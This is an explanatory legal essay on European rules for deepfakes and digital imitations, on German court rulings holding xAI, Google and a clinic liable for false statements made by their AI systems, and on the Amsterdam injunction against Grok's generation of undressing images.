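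## Why are some civil-law countries passing new laws on digital imitations?

German and Chinese courts have both protected cloned voices under rules that predate the spread of generative AI, but other civil-law countries are writing new laws for different reasons. Denmark's government put a bill to parliament on 8 October 2026, mainly to get platforms to remove fakes quickly. Italy made harmful deepfakes a crime in 2025 because legislators wanted to punish people who spread them. Spain is revising a 1982 act that already protects the voice because its government wants the act to cover AI explicitly. A Dutch proposal would create a new right close to copyright.

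### What Danish law already covers

Denmark is unusual among civil-law countries because it has no general civil code. Its courts protect a person's image through two unwritten principles. One, from a 1965 Supreme Court case about the actor Buster Larsen, forbids commercial use of someone's picture without consent. The other entitles people, famous or not, to compensation if publishing their picture unlawfully infringes their rights.

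Danish marketing law requires consent to use a person's picture in advertising, but it applies only when there is a commercial purpose. Section 264e of the Criminal Code sets a penalty of up to six months in prison for improperly manipulating someone's appearance and sharing the result. It also covers making a sexual fake without sharing it. Prosecutors usually leave these cases to the victim, who must bring a private prosecution and show that the accused acted intentionally and improperly.

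In 2021, an unknown Instagram account sent the Danish streamer Marie Watson one of her own holiday photographs, altered to make her look naked, according to AP's *Denmark eyes new law to protect citizens from AI deepfakes*. A victim like her may have a good claim but not know whom to sue. If the picture starts to circulate, she needs the platform to remove it.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires platforms to let people report illegal content, and a platform that ignores a report risks losing its safe harbour from liability. But other laws define what is illegal, and a moderator cannot easily apply an unwritten principle that depends on the circumstances. The Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act* (2025) therefore states that the main purpose of the new rules is to trigger the DSA's removal duties.

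### The Danish bill

Nine parties agreed on the plan on 26 June 2025, according to a text published by the Danish culture ministry. The current culture minister, Zenia Stampe, belongs to one of them. On the day she introduced the bill, B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reported that someone had once turned a photograph from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak.

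The ministry's 2025 draft contains the detailed rules. The October bill follows the same agreement, and press accounts of the bill match the draft on consent, satire and performers, but the exact wording may have changed since.

Section 73a of the draft requires a person's consent before anyone makes available to the public a realistic, digitally generated imitation of that person's physical characteristics, including appearance, voice and movements. The protection applies to every living person, including foreigners, and lasts for 50 years after death. It covers imitations made with simple editing software as well as those made with AI.

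"Realistic" means that people could confuse the imitation with the real person. The ban doesn't cover a portrait that looks like a painting or an imitation set in an obvious fantasy world. It probably wouldn't cover a fake with neon green skin either, but it might still cover one with discreet elf ears.

A clear label also usually removes the risk of confusion, so the Danish right no longer applies. The German right is broader, and a label would probably not have protected the YouTuber who used Manfred Lehmann's voice from liability. A Danish actor whose labelled clone was used to sell T-shirts would have to rely on the older rules about commercial use.

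The publisher must prove that the imitated person consented. Consent must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person can withdraw it for future publications at any time. If they gave it as part of a contract, however, ordinary contract law determines the consequences of withdrawing it. The imitated person does not have to show that the publisher acted intentionally or improperly, so someone who innocently reposts a fake also breaks the rule. Breaking the rule carries no criminal penalty.

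The ban does not apply to imitations that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of power or society. However, this exception does not protect misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or essential interests, whether or not the publisher knew that the content was dangerous. The ministry's examples are a fake police chief who urges the public to take the law into their own hands and a fake celebrity who tells people to make a large financial transaction.

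In both examples, the fake mostly endangers the people who believe it, but the right to stop it belongs to the person it imitates. The draft therefore uses a personality right partly to protect the public, and this protection depends on whether the police chief or the celebrity cares enough to act.

Justitia, a Danish think tank, objected that Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation", which could leave satirists unsure what they may publish. A member of parliament raised this concern with the minister, as recorded in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, and asked whether the government had documented any deepfakes that threatened democracy in Denmark. The ministry's notes define the term as untrue or misleading information that could harm someone's life, reputation, health or property. But that definition covers much ordinary error, so the law's limits depend mostly on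 the requirement of serious danger. Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it.

News organisations may show a fake without consent when they need it to report on current events. The ban also does not cover private sharing, so someone could play a fake speech by a friend at a party. The message sent to Watson would probably not count as making the picture available to the public, so the Criminal Code would be the better remedy for fakes that reach only the victim.

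The draft set a start date of 1 July 2026, but Denmark first had to notify the EU of it. The European Commission issued comments on 3 February 2026, according to its *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). A country must take such comments into account as far as possible, but they do not block a law. The bill still needed parliament's approval when Stampe introduced it in October, according to The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026). She hoped it would take effect at the start of January 2027.

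### What copyright law adds and what it costs

Headlines about the Danish plan often promised people copyright in their own bodies. The ministry's notes describe section 73a as a personal right that happens to sit in the Copyright Act, and the draft even renames the statute the "Copyright etc. Act". The ministry chose this location because the act already regulates much of the material from which people make imitations, and because the draft also creates a second, closely related right for performers, in section 65a. Performers get much more of copyright's machinery than everybody else:

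| | Everyone (section 73a) | Performers and artists (section 65a) |
|---|---|---|
| What the right protects | Appearance, voice, movements | A performance, such as an author reading a book aloud |
| Whom it protects | People of any nationality | Nationals and residents of the European Economic Area |
| Court order to remove a fake | Yes | Yes |
| Money | Ordinary rules on damages | Reasonable payment for the use, plus damages, under the Copyright Act |
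| Collective licensing | No | Yes |
| Special copyright duties for sharing platforms | No | Yes |
| Criminal penalty | No | No |

Collective licensing lets an organisation license many performers' rights at once, which the ministry considers practical for mass uses. The ministry excluded personal characteristics from this system because they are so closely tied to the person. The special platform duties come from Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which makes a service such as YouTube responsible for unlicensed material that its users upload, unless it has made its best efforts to get permission and to keep out the works that rights holders have identified.

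For ordinary people, then, the Copyright Act mainly adds a court's power to order a fake removed from the medium that carries it, a power the draft extends to social media. The faster route, a notice to the platform, does not depend on copyright. The DSA covers content that is illegal under any national or EU law, so a ban with the same wording in a separate act would trigger the same duties. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) similarly describes the draft as a legal basis for using the DSA's procedures against unauthorised imitations.

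Placing the right in copyright law also has drawbacks. People may expect remedies that section 73a does not provide, such as payment on the performers' terms. Courts may borrow ideas from copyright when they interpret a right that concerns dignity. The ministry's notes also allow people to transfer, by agreement, the consent and the right to later use of the imitation. If that wording survives, a modelling agency could obtain a young model's consent and pass it to an AI company the model has never heard of.

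### The Netherlands, Spain and Italy

The Dutch proposal would create a related right, also called a neighbouring right, which is the kind of right French performers rely on. Since 1912, the Dutch Copyright Act has let people object to the publication of their portrait if they have a reasonable interest in doing so. The Netherlands, like Germany with its Art Copyright Act, has therefore long protected a personality right alongside copyright.

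The Dutch portrait right can also cover imitations. In a 2022 case about an online grocer's video with a lookalike of the racing driver Max Verstappen, the Dutch Supreme Court held that a picture of a lookalike can count as a portrait of the person imitated. Dirk Visser, a law professor quoted in Leiden University's *Danish citizens to get copyright to their whole body* (2025), says there are already various ways to challenge deepfakes, starting with the portrait right. The related right was still a proposal in August 2025.

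Spain's Organic Act 1/1982 protects honour, privacy and image in civil law, and lists the commercial use of a person's name, voice or image as an unlawful interference. Unlike a German voice actor, a Spanish one can therefore rely on a statute that expressly covers voice. Once the claimant proves the interference, the court presumes that it caused harm and can also award the claimant the profits made from it. The rights are inalienable, but people can consent to particular uses. They can later withdraw that consent, though they may have to compensate the other side.

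Spain's 1982 act is weakest on non-commercial fakes of a voice and on generated images that start from no real recording. Judges can probably cover both through the act's broader rules, but a claimant cannot be sure in advance. In January 2026 the Spanish cabinet approved a preliminary draft of a new act that would treat the use of AI-made images and voices without consent as an unlawful interference. It would permit satire and fiction about public figures if the maker discloses the use of AI, and would let young people consent to the use of their image from age 16. The draft then had to go through consultation and back to the cabinet before it could reach parliament, so the 1982 act still applies.

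Italy created a criminal offence for harmful deepfakes in Law 132 of 2025, its general AI law, which has been in force since 10 October 2025. The law added Article 612-quater to the Penal Code, which punishes anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by spreading, without consent, AI-falsified images, videos or voices that could pass as genuine. The sentence is one to five years in prison, far above the French maximum for ordinary deepfakes. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim to bring a case.

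This offence is narrower than the Danish ban because it requires actual harm, intent and the use of AI. It leaves Italian civil law unchanged, and that law already protects people broadly against imitation of their identity. In 1984 a Rome judge ruled for the singer Lucio Dalla against an advertiser that had shown only a woollen cap and small round glasses, because the public associated them with him. Italy did not need a new civil right to cover AI-generated faces, but its legislators evidently thought civil claims would not deter people who spread fakes anonymously.

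### The dispute over copyright

In August 2025 the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz argued in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Deepfake Bills in Denmark and the Netherlands* that the Danish and Dutch proposals were the right idea in the wrong legal framework. In October a member of the Danish parliament raised the same objection in a question to the culture minister, recorded in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025). The Danish bill is meant to stop people from sharing imitations, whereas copyright traditionally encourages sharing through licences and payment.

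Some critics worry that making these rights tradable will encourage people to sign them away. An app could ask for a licence to its users' faces in its terms of service, and a performer short of work could sell the rights to their voice for a fee as small as the Seoul singer's. These critics also argue that portrait rights, data protection and the law of unlawful acts already give victims a claim.

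The best reply to Hugenholtz's objection is that a market in faces and voices already exists, and that courts help to run it, as German courts do when they award licence fees. The Danish draft is in some ways less commercial than that market, because it keeps ordinary people's right out of collective licensing and requires consent that the person can withdraw. The objection is stronger against the Dutch proposal, because people can normally sell related rights. It is also stronger against the Danish sentence on transferring consent.

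The Scientific American opinion piece *To Solve the Deepfake Problem, People Need the Rights to Their Own Image* urges the United States to borrow from Denmark, arguing that convincing fakes threaten society as well as individuals. The strongest practical argument for a new right against digital imitations is speed. Lehmann needed nearly two years to get from his warning letter to a judgment, even though he could identify the defendant. With a simple, exclusive right, a person could tell a platform that the face is theirs and that they never agreed to its use, and the publisher would have to prove otherwise.

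But that advantage comes from the clear ban and the reversed burden of proof, and a personality statute could include both. Faster removal also has a drawback, because platforms that risk liability will probably remove too much, including some satire, as critics of the Brazilian ruling expect in Brazil. The Danish exception protects satirists in court, but many of them will never get to court. If the main harm is to public trust, a private right is an incomplete answer, since a politician has no reason to object to a flattering fake.

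On balance, Denmark has a better case for adopting a new prohibition than for putting it in the Copyright Act. Its image right is unwritten, so it gains a good deal from a short rule that platforms can apply. Spain and the Netherlands gain less, because victims there can already rely on statutes. The case for using copyright is strongest for performers, because imitations of them compete directly with their own recordings.

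### Publishers, platforms and developers

These texts mainly target whoever publishes or spreads the imitation. The Danish ban reaches platforms through the DSA, and the performers' right adds duties under copyright law. The Italian offence applies to the person who spreads the fake. As published, none of the texts puts a general duty on the company that built the tool, unlike the EU's separate ban on AI systems that digitally undress people.

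The new laws can still cover a developer that publishes the output itself. When Grok posts pictures directly on X, that would count as making them available to the public under the Danish draft, and X could not use lack of intent as a defence. The ban would not cover an image generator that returns a picture only to the user who asked for it. The ministry deliberately left making imitations outside the ban because it considered publication the harm that justified the protection.

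Section 84 of the Danish Copyright Act lets a court order the destruction of tools used mainly to produce or use unlawful copies, and the ministry expects this power to apply to section 73a as well. A voice model built to copy one actor and used mostly for unauthorised videos might qualify. A general-purpose model would not, because most of its uses are lawful. The court must also check that the order is proportionate.

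The old Spanish act may be the most useful of these laws against a developer. It prohibits anyone from using a person's voice commercially, so an actor could argue from the words of the statute that selling a clone is itself an infringement. German and French actors cannot make that argument from their statutes. The Spanish voice actors who were considering legal action in November 2026 could test the argument without waiting for parliament to pass a new law.

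## Is an AI company liable when its system says something false about someone?

German courts have issued interim orders requiring two AI companies to stop spreading false statements that their systems wrote. Hamburg's regional court issued one against xAI on 23 September 2025 (LG Hamburg, 2025), and a regional court in Munich issued one against Google on 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026). Unlike the YouTuber in Lehmann's case, both companies ran the AI themselves. Neither order awarded compensation.

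The claimants were a campaign group and two publishing companies. German courts give organisations a narrower personality right, which protects their reputation and is not based on human dignity. An individual whom a chatbot falsely links to fraud should have at least as strong a claim. Individuals can also ask for a correction under the GDPR, which does not protect companies.

### Direct and indirect liability

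German lawyers call the target of an order under section 1004 of the Civil Code a *Störer*, or interferer. A direct interferer causes the infringement by their own conduct, as a newspaper does when it prints a false accusation. An indirect interferer willingly contributes to the infringement and has the legal power to prevent it, as a company does when it hosts a forum where a user posts the accusation.

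Because anyone who runs a large website will eventually contribute to something unlawful, the courts hold an indirect interferer liable only if it has breached a duty to check. For online services, this duty normally begins when somebody complains about a specific statement, whereas a newspaper can be liable before anyone complains.

A service can lose the lighter duty by adopting other people's content as its own. Judges ask whether a reasonable average user would conclude that the operator has visibly taken responsibility for the content. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) has told lower courts to be cautious about finding that a service has adopted content in this way.

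### The older rulings on search

In 2018 the BGH gave search engines the lighter duty. It reasoned that people cannot make sensible use of the internet without them, and that a search company has no contact with the people who wrote the pages it lists, so it usually cannot find out whether a disputed claim is true. The company therefore has to act only after specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. If the facts are in dispute, the victim usually has to pursue whoever wrote the page.

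An earlier case is closer to generative AI, because Google's software produced the offending words. In 2010 the founder of a company selling food supplements and cosmetics found that Google suggested adding "Scientology" or "fraud" when he typed his name. He said he had no connection with either. The lower courts dismissed his claim because they thought the suggestions showed only what other people had searched for or what linked pages contained.

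The BGH overturned that result in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013). It reasoned that users expect a suggestion to relate to the name they typed, so these suggestions implied a factual connection between the man and Scientology or fraud. Because Google's program had made the connection, the suggestions were Google's own content, and the safe harbour for other people's content did not apply.

Even so, the judges did not require Google to check its suggestions in advance. Offering the software was a lawful business, and a harmful combination arose only through what users typed. The judges could fault Google only for failing to take precautions. Once it knew of a violation, it was in principle responsible and had to prevent others of the same kind. The BGH sent the case back to the lower court to apply these rules.

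The ruling treats whether a statement is the company's own separately from when the company must act. It decided the first question against Google and the second largely in Google's favor. An AI company can therefore accept that a chatbot's answer is its own statement and still argue that it need not act until somebody complains.

### Campact against xAI

Campact is a German campaign group funded by private donations. On 6 August 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok replied to a user on X with a list of German institutions described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, with the claim that a high share of its money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly.

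Because the claim harmed Campact's reputation, xAI had to show that it was true. xAI had a chance to respond but did not address the facts, so the court treated the claim as false. The order is weak evidence of how a court would rule if an AI company defended its chatbot's claim with documents.

The judges held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post, and they saw no reason to think that users of X would discount it because of that. Grok described its own statements as based on facts, which would lead users to give them more weight. xAI was responsible because it ran the account and had at least adopted the statement by presenting it there. The judges dealt with this in only a few sentences and did not discuss the autocomplete ruling or the DSA's safe harbour.

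xAI faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Unlike a French daily penalty, this fine goes to the state, and a court can impose it only if the company was at fault for the breach. If Grok repeated the claim although xAI had done everything it reasonably could, the company should escape the fine. According to heise's *LG Hamburg*, xAI could still contest the order, and the main proceedings were pending. When heise tested Grok, it answered correctly that taxes do not fund Campact.

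### How Google's summary became Google's own statement

The Munich judges examined the law more thoroughly because Google contested almost every point. In January 2026, people who searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam" saw an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes above the search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word.

The summary began with "Yes". It accused the publisher and its subsidiary of luring customers into subscriptions and changing names to conceal what they had done, and it linked them to unrelated companies. The first source it cited was a law firm's warning about someone else, which mentioned neither the publisher nor its subsidiary.

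The publishers complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

In court, Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information, so it was at most an indirect interferer and nobody had notified it of an obvious violation. The judges rejected this defence in several steps:

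- The summary was Google's own statement. It answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and advised readers what to do. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.
- Above all, the summary made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, including the link between the publishers and the unrelated companies.
- The 2018 reasoning on search engines did not fit. Google can compare its summary with the pages behind it without contacting their authors, and people can use the internet perfectly well without AI summaries.
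- The autocomplete ruling did not fit either, because the summary gave an answer, while autocomplete had only proposed a question.
- It did not help Google that users could check the links. The summary was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, and it would be of little use if readers had to verify it every time.

The judges thought the lighter duty would leave a gap in the protection of personality rights. The publishers could not sue the people who wrote the linked pages, because those people had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be answerable for a false statement that took some investigation to disprove.

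Google also lost the safe harbour in Article 6(1) of the DSA because it had done more than host other people's information. The safe harbour would not have protected it from an injunction, since Article 6(4) lets national courts order a service to end an infringement. Losing the safe harbour would matter more in a claim for damages.

The right to free expression protected Google less than it would protect a newspaper. The judges classed the general accusation of dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law normally protects strongly. But this opinion rested on false facts, and it expressed nobody's conviction because an algorithm had produced it. The judges saw the summaries mainly as a business activity.

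Google had to produce evidence for the damaging factual claims, and anonymous customer complaints on review sites were not enough. The publishers lost on two points. They had not disproved the claim that they worked with a particular debt collector, which was not damaging in itself. They also objected to an accusation that readers could at most have inferred from the summary.

By the hearing, Google's summary had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The judges still made the order, because the AI might produce the old claims again and Google had not signed an undertaking to stop.

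The judgment is less strict than it first appears. The judges said it might be reasonable to require a check only after a complaint, but they did not have to decide this because the publishers had complained twice. However, they refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations. A duty that starts with a complaint but covers all false statements would fit the autocomplete ruling, whose headnotes require knowledge of an unlawful violation but not that the violation be obvious.

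The judges' distinction based on whether people need a service to use the internet is one of their weaker ones. Nobody needs autocomplete to use the internet, yet the BGH gave Google the lighter duty for it. The argument about the gap in protection is more persuasive because it depends on who else the victim could sue.

Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). It called the ruling wrong and said that most of its summaries are accurate, though they can miss context or misread web pages (Ferra.ru, *Google обжалует решение суда ФРГ по ошибкам в ИИ-ответах*, 2026). There appears to have been no appeal decision by early December. Interim cases like this one end at the higher regional court, so the BGH could rule on the Munich dispute only if the parties also went through a full trial.

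### The opposite view from Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026), the court that had decided Lehmann's case, took nearly the opposite view of the same Google product. A perfume company had asked the court to stop Google's AI from naming the company's brands when users searched for cheap imitations.

The Berlin judges held that a reasonably attentive user sees an AI summary as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to create its own content. They also found that Google does not steer the summary's content, because it depends on what other people have published.

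The two rulings do not formally conflict. The perfume company relied on EU trade mark law, under which a company infringes a brand only if it uses the brand in its own commercial communication. The perfume company also did not complain that the AI had invented anything, whereas the Munich judges treated the summary as Google's own mainly because it contained invented claims.

Liability is less clear when a system faithfully summarizes a false web page. Some of the accusations in the Munich case may have come from customer reviews, and the judges held that Google had adopted them by rewording them. Under the Berlin reasoning, the accusations would have remained other people's claims. The argument about a gap in protection is weaker here, because the victim could at least sue the page's author.

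Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, argues that German courts are converging on direct liability for AI output, and cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich. The Berlin decision makes this conclusion look premature, at least for search summaries.

### Should a company answer only for carelessness?

Some scholars would not treat the company as a direct interferer. Feng, in *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs*, argues that the AI system produces the output, often in ways the company cannot foresee, so the company resembles a platform that hosts other people's posts. Feng therefore thinks it should be liable only if it negligently breaches a duty of care. Feng accepts that the DSA's safe harbour does not apply directly, because users do not supply the output, but would use the same reasoning.

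Under this proposal, the duty would normally begin when the person affected notifies the provider, or when the illegality is so clear that the provider should have noticed it. The provider would then have to prevent the same output from appearing again. Only riskier services, such as a site where users train and share models that imitate a particular character, would have to look for violations on their own initiative.

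A court in Kiel held the operator of an automated business information portal directly liable for false information, even though the operator did not know of the error. Feng's main objection to direct liability is that it would force providers to monitor every output, which could be technically impracticable and disproportionately expensive. False statements about people are also hard to filter, because software cannot recognise them by comparing them with a list of protected works.

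The weak point of this argument is the comparison with a hosting company. A host has a lighter duty because somebody else wrote the post and the victim can pursue that person, but when a chatbot invents a criminal record, there is no other author to pursue.

The Higher Regional Court in Hamm rejected a similar defence on 12 May 2026. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, had sued a cosmetic clinic because the chatbot on its website wrongly told visitors that its two directors were specialists in plastic surgery. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that a contractor had trained it only on the clinic's own accurate texts.

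The judges replied that the duty of care the clinic relied on covers violations by third parties, and a chatbot is not a third party. They also found that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot, because after the complaint it stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a word filter. They added that the clinic would have lost even under a duty of care, because it should have expected patients to ask about qualifications and should have tested the chatbot before launch. The case concerned misleading advertising, so the same court might treat a claim over personality rights differently. The judges allowed an appeal to the BGH.

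Feng's concern about cost is a stronger argument against damages than against an order to stop. Damages already require fault, so a provider that had no reason to know of a claim its system invented would have a good defence. An order to stop does not require fault, but under German procedure a claimant who sues without first warning the company usually pays the legal costs if the company concedes at once.

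The best rule is probably a compromise under which a company must stop a false statement as soon as it learns of it, even if the falsehood takes some work to confirm, but owes damages only if it was careless. Most victims will complain before they sue, so having to notify the company first would add little burden. Providers would also not have to check every sentence about every person, which would be impossible.

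### Does this reach a private chat?

According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the Hamburg judges could apply the traditional standards of press law because the statement had been published in a public post. Most people see a chatbot's answers in private, so a company could argue that those answers were never published.

This defence is probably weak when the user asks about somebody else, because telling even one person something false and damaging about another can violate personality rights in German law. Google's summaries are similar, since the AI writes a new text for each search. Someone who asks a chatbot only about themselves has a harder case, because no third party has seen the answer. They could still argue that the chatbot will probably tell others the same thing, since section 1004 also covers infringements that a claimant has reason to fear.

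A company's liability can depend on how the user worded the question. In a Munich copyright case over song lyrics that a language model had reproduced, the court held the model's operators responsible, not its users, because the prompts were simple (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). It accepted that control over the output could pass to a user who provoked it. The Hamm judges left open whether a company is liable for replies to leading questions. The case against the company is strongest when the user asked a neutral question, as is the Brazilian argument that X was a co-author of Grok's images.

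Chatbots often carry a notice that they make mistakes, and such notices have sometimes helped AI companies in American defamation suits. The Munich judges stressed that Google's summary had none. But a general notice would probably not be enough in Germany. When the clinic in Hamm argued that consumers know AI makes errors, the judges there replied that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans.

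Part of the Munich reasoning is also weaker for a chatbot that answers without searching the web. Google could compare its summary with the linked pages, but an answer drawn only from a model's training has no list of sources. The company would find it harder to check a complaint, though the victim would be even less likely to find another author to sue.

Proving what the system generated is also difficult, because the same question can produce a different answer the next day. The publishers in Munich relied on saved copies of the summaries and printouts of a search page. A user would have to keep the whole conversation, including earlier messages that might have prompted the false claim.

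### When another company runs the model

xAI and Google both developed their systems and presented the output to the public, so neither court had to separate the two roles. The Hamburg judges relied on xAI's role as operator of the account. The Munich judges mentioned both that Google offered the AI to users and that it controlled the algorithms.

The court in Hamm held the clinic liable for a chatbot that a contractor had built. If a bank's chatbot falsely tells a user that a customer has been convicted of fraud, the bank is therefore the obvious defendant. It chose to put the chatbot on its website, and the user will understand the answer as the bank's.

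The company that supplied the underlying model would be harder to hold liable. It has not presented the statement to anyone as its own, so a court would probably not treat it as a direct interferer. It could still be an indirect interferer, because it willingly contributed to the system that produced the statement. Its liability would then depend on whether it had the legal power to prevent the infringement and could reasonably do so.

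A developer that runs the model on its own servers and sells access can usually add a filter or enforce its contract with the bank, but one that has published its model for anyone to download can do neither once a copy is running on someone else's computers.

Feng would exempt developers of both downloadable models and models accessed over the internet, even after the victim notifies them, because the business customer decides how to use the model and is better placed to foresee errors. This is convincing for downloadable models, but the exemption seems too broad for access over the internet. If a model repeats the same invented conviction in hundreds of products, the victim would have to find and notify every business that uses it, while the developer might be able to block the claim for all of them. Requiring a developer that still runs the model to act after notice would be a modest demand.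 No German court appears to have imposed such a duty on this kind of developer for a false statement.

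## Can a court order a foreign company to change its image generator?

On 26 March 2026, the Amsterdam district court prohibited xAI from using Grok to digitally undress residents of the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of noncompliance (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2026). Earlier German orders against xAI and Google stopped particular statements about particular claimants, whereas the Amsterdam order restricts a function of the product and protects people who were not named in the case. According to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026), it is the first European injunction against an AI image generator over sexual images made without consent.

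The claimant, Offlimits, is a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse. It began in 1995 as a hotline for reporting child sexual abuse images. According to its *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026), Offlimits received more than 9,000 requests for help with sexual images in 2025, and hundreds of reports about images edited or generated with AI. A Dutch victim support fund backed the case.

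### Eleven days of Grok images

Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that X users could edit pictures on the site with Grok. A button on each picture led to Grok, where another button posted the result back to X. Nobody told the person in the picture about the edit. After an outcry, xAI limited image generation to paying users around 9 January. On 14 January, X announced technical measures against edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

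The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit organisation, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images that appeared on X in the eleven days to 8 January, or roughly 190 a minute. It estimated that 23,338 of them appeared to show children. The researchers estimated the total from a sample, so the result depends on how they chose the sample and on what they classed as "sexualised", a wider category than nudity.

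The figure for children is less certain than its precision suggests, because it rests on a much smaller part of the sample and on judgments about how old somebody looks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, a stronger claim than CCDH made. A sexualised picture of someone who looks young is not always illegal, and the Amsterdam judge found one such picture hard to classify.

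The judge listed the estimate among the facts, but the outcome did not depend on it. By the hearing, the parties were disputing whether Grok could still produce such images in March.

### What Offlimits asked for

Offlimits wrote to the companies on 4 February 2026, demanding that they stop, and at first received no reply. The court agreed to a quick hearing and gave its judgment seven weeks after the letter. Jahangir reports that Offlimits thought regulators were moving too slowly. The European Commission's inquiry into X, which began in January, was still pending in December.

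The defendants were xAI in California, X Corp in Texas, and XIUC, the Irish company that runs X in Europe. Offlimits wanted xAI to stop producing sexual images that undress real people without their explicit consent, and images that count as child sexual abuse material under Dutch law. It also wanted the two X companies to take Grok off the network for as long as xAI disobeyed. It did not claim damages or ask the companies to remove existing images worldwide. According to the summons, Offlimits limited its claims so that a judge could easily grant them.

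It gave a longer list of legal grounds, which included the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, the DSA, the GDPR, general tort law and the Dutch portrait right. The judge needed only two:

- Undressing a real person without consent violates the GDPR.
- Generating child sexual abuse material, or making it possible, violates Article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code. This is the general tort clause, and it covers conduct that breaches unwritten standards of proper behaviour.

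The judge's reasoning did not involve the portrait right, and the order does not rest on any personality right. The judge did mention the private sphere of the person depicted, so the order protects much the same interests as a personality right.

The GDPR had a practical advantage over the portrait right for Offlimits because, like Brazil's data protection law, it covers editing a photograph even if nobody publishes the result. Offlimits also cited *Russmedia*, a December 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that an online marketplace must check for explicit consent before it publishes an advertisement containing sensitive data about a person, and that it cannot use the safe harbour to avoid its duties under the GDPR. The Amsterdam judge did not cite *Russmedia*, though Jahangir sees the same logic in the order. The argument is stronger against xAI than against a marketplace,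 because xAI's own system makes the picture.

### Jurisdiction over companies in California, Texas and Ireland

None of the defendants was based in the Netherlands, so the judge had to find a ground for hearing each claim against each company.

| | Undressing real people | Child sexual abuse material |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | GDPR | General tort clause |
| xAI | Court where the person concerned lives (GDPR) | Close connection with the other claims (Dutch procedural law) |
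| XIUC | Court where the person concerned lives (GDPR) | Court where the harm occurs (EU law) |
| X Corp | Close connection with the other claims | Close connection, but no power to ban distribution abroad |

Article 79(2) of the GDPR lets people sue a controller, the company that decides why and how to use their data, in the EU country where they live. The privacy policies of xAI and XIUC name those companies as the controllers for people in the Netherlands. The judge treated Offlimits as the person concerned. This stretches the term, since a foundation has no personal data of its own, but Offlimits had cited several Dutch rulings that allow interest groups to use Article 79(2).

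The GDPR did not give the court jurisdiction over the claims about child sexual abuse material, because the child in a generated image may not exist. The judge instead took jurisdiction over XIUC under the Brussels I bis Regulation, the EU's rules on which country's courts may hear a case. That regulation does not normally apply to defendants outside the EU, so for the American companies the judge relied on the Dutch rule about connected claims.

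Although X Corp does not offer X in the Netherlands, the judge prohibited it from offering Grok on X as long as Grok generates images undressing people who live in the Netherlands, because those people suffer the harm at home even if the images circulate only abroad. A Dutch court could not rule on images of invented children that circulate only abroad, however serious the material, because such images have no real victim living in the Netherlands.

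### A foundation without named victims

Offlimits sued as a foundation, and none of the people shown undressed in the images was a claimant. Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code lets a foundation sue to protect the similar interests of other people if its articles of association cover those interests and it safeguards them adequately. The full test includes requirements on governance and funding. The article allows a lighter version for cases with an idealistic aim, and the judge applied it because Offlimits had no profit motive and wanted no damages. Offlimits did not have to name its supporters or prove how many it had.

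The article also requires an attempt to negotiate, and the companies argued that Offlimits had not tried hard enough. The judge rejected this because the companies had ignored Offlimits's February letter and invited it to a meeting only after it had sued.

This type of claim suits undressing tools because victims do not have to come forward, and many would not want to discuss the pictures in open court. The Brazilian authorities' action against X also spared victims from coming forward, but a private foundation can bring this type of claim before a civil judge. The foundation can act even where no one holds a personality right, as with images of children who do not exist.

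Foundations have to choose between speed and compensation. Since 2020, a Dutch statute has made full collective proceedings much more complex, and an earlier case in which Offlimits sought only an injunction took more than two years. Most of the extra rules do not apply to interim proceedings. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights foundation, also used interim proceedings against Meta, the owner of Facebook, and the Amsterdam court of appeal ruled on Meta's appeal two weeks before the Grok judgment (Gerechtshof Amsterdam, 2026). In November, Offlimits, the consumers' association and another foundation asked the Amsterdam court to ban Meta's camera glasses, according to Drimble's *Rechter beslist over verbod op Meta-bril vanwege misbruik met stiekem filmen* (2026).

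### Why the judge doubted the safeguards

The companies said they also wanted to prevent such images and that their terms of use prohibited them. They pointed to safeguards introduced on 4 and 20 January, so the judge had to decide only whether the safeguards worked.

The companies' explanation raised doubts. They claimed that Grok could not generate child sexual abuse material, but also that nobody could technically guarantee full compliance. They described safeguards for Grok's website and for Grok inside X, but apparently not for the Grok app.

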